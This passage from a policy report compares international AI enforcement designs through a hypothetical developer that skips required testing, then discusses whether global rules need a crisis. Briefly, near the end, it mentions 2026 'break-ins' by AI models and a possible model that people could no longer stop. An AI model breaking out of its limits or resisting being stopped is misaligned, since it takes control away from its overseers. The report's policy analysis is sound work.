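| Industry self-regulator | Other members and accredited auditors | The self-regulator | Membership and reputation; its business, if the law makes membership compulsory | None to start; the United States to make it compulsory |
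| National licensing | Testers and evaluators inside the company | The national regulator | Permission to train or release a model | The developer's home state |
| Market access with mutual recognition | Approved laboratories and regulators | Each importing government | Sales in member countries | The United States, the EU and other large markets |
| Checks on chips | Chip makers, inspectors and satellites | Governments that control exports or data centres | New chips, or the use of existing ones | The main chip-making states, including China |
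| International agency | Its inspectors or auditors | Mostly the member states | Trade and chips for all companies in its country | The United States and China |

A hypothetical developer called Juniper releases a model in 2029 without the outside test that member countries require. Juniper's home country has joined none of the arrangements. The company earns $2 billion a year, 40 percent of it from customers in member countries, and trained the model on 10,000 chips in about three months.

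The industry self-regulator could publish a warning, but it could not expel a company that had never joined. Google might refuse to rent Juniper servers, but if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to shut out a competitor, they would risk another antitrust suit. A national licence would not help much, because Juniper's own government does not require one. An American regulator could act only against Juniper's American sales, staff or servers.

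A market ban would be a harsher penalty. Anyone could see that the model was on sale without a certificate, so the result would depend on whether governments acted. Skipping a three-month test might bring forward $500 million of sales. A one-year ban would cost Juniper $800 million, so it should expect to lose money by skipping the test if it thinks a ban is at least 63 percent likely (500/800). If members bought only 20 percent of its output, the ban would cost $400 million, and even a certain ban would not deter it. A market-access agreement is therefore a much stronger deterrent once it includes most of a developer's customers.

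Chip records might have revealed the training run months before the release, giving governments time to warn Juniper. The records would not show whether anyone had tested the model. Exporting countries could refuse to sell Juniper more chips. That would hamper its next model, but this one would stay on sale.

An agency that certified countries could pressure Juniper's government by withdrawing or refusing to grant the country's certificate. Other companies there would then lose foreign customers and chips because of Juniper, and would probably lobby for a testing law. That pressure could take years to work. Thailand took more than nine years to regain its top American aviation rating.

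All five designs do much worse if Juniper lets anyone download the model. Juniper may then earn little from member countries, and nobody can recall the copies. Governments could still forbid regulated businesses to use the model, so a German college would have to remove it from its admissions agent, but a criminal abroad could ignore the ban. For open-weight models, only a check before release can prevent the harm, and only Juniper's own government could compel one. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap.

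### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. Safety law offers many examples. Governments negotiated the first international convention on safety at sea after the Titanic sank in 1912. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, they adopted two conventions, on early warning of nuclear accidents and on helping the victims.

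Governments agreed on the Chernobyl conventions quickly, partly because negotiators had a text to start from. The IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, though few governments had shown much interest in making them binding before the explosion. The two conventions also required fairly little of states. A general convention on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994, and it relies on states to review one another's reports.

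Other disasters produced much slower agreement. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. Even then, they left its most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for later talks. A crisis makes agreement more likely but does not guarantee it, and governments can agree before one occurs. They signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer but had not yet settled its cause.

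The break-ins of 2026 were a small test of the argument. They helped bring six companies to the White House within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure, but the resulting accord had no penalties. Perhaps the harm was too slight, and a larger incident might produce a stronger rule, though it might also produce a worse one. Anthropic first treated its models' break-ins mainly as an operational failure and revised that view two months later, so a law written in between could have addressed the wrong cause. If a crisis involved a model that people could no longer stop, they might have no chance to write rules afterwards.

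There are also serious objections to acting early. Regulators may misjudge which systems are dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A treaty based on those fears could have restricted models that now seem harmless. Strict rules also delay useful products, including medical ones, and a country that adopts them alone takes on those delays while other countries share the added safety.

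These objections are strongest against permanent limits on what anyone may build and much weaker against measures that governments could easily reverse, such as giving testers access to models, keeping a register of chips and reporting incidents in a common format. Legislators could also make a mandatory test expire unless they renewed it.

Governments could prepare the more drastic measures without adopting them. They could draft the treaty text, agree on which events would reopen negotiations, and practise a joint inspection at a data centre whose owner had volunteered. Work on chip inspections in particular needs to start early, because engineers cannot develop a tamper-proof way to record a chip's activity in the weeks after a disaster.
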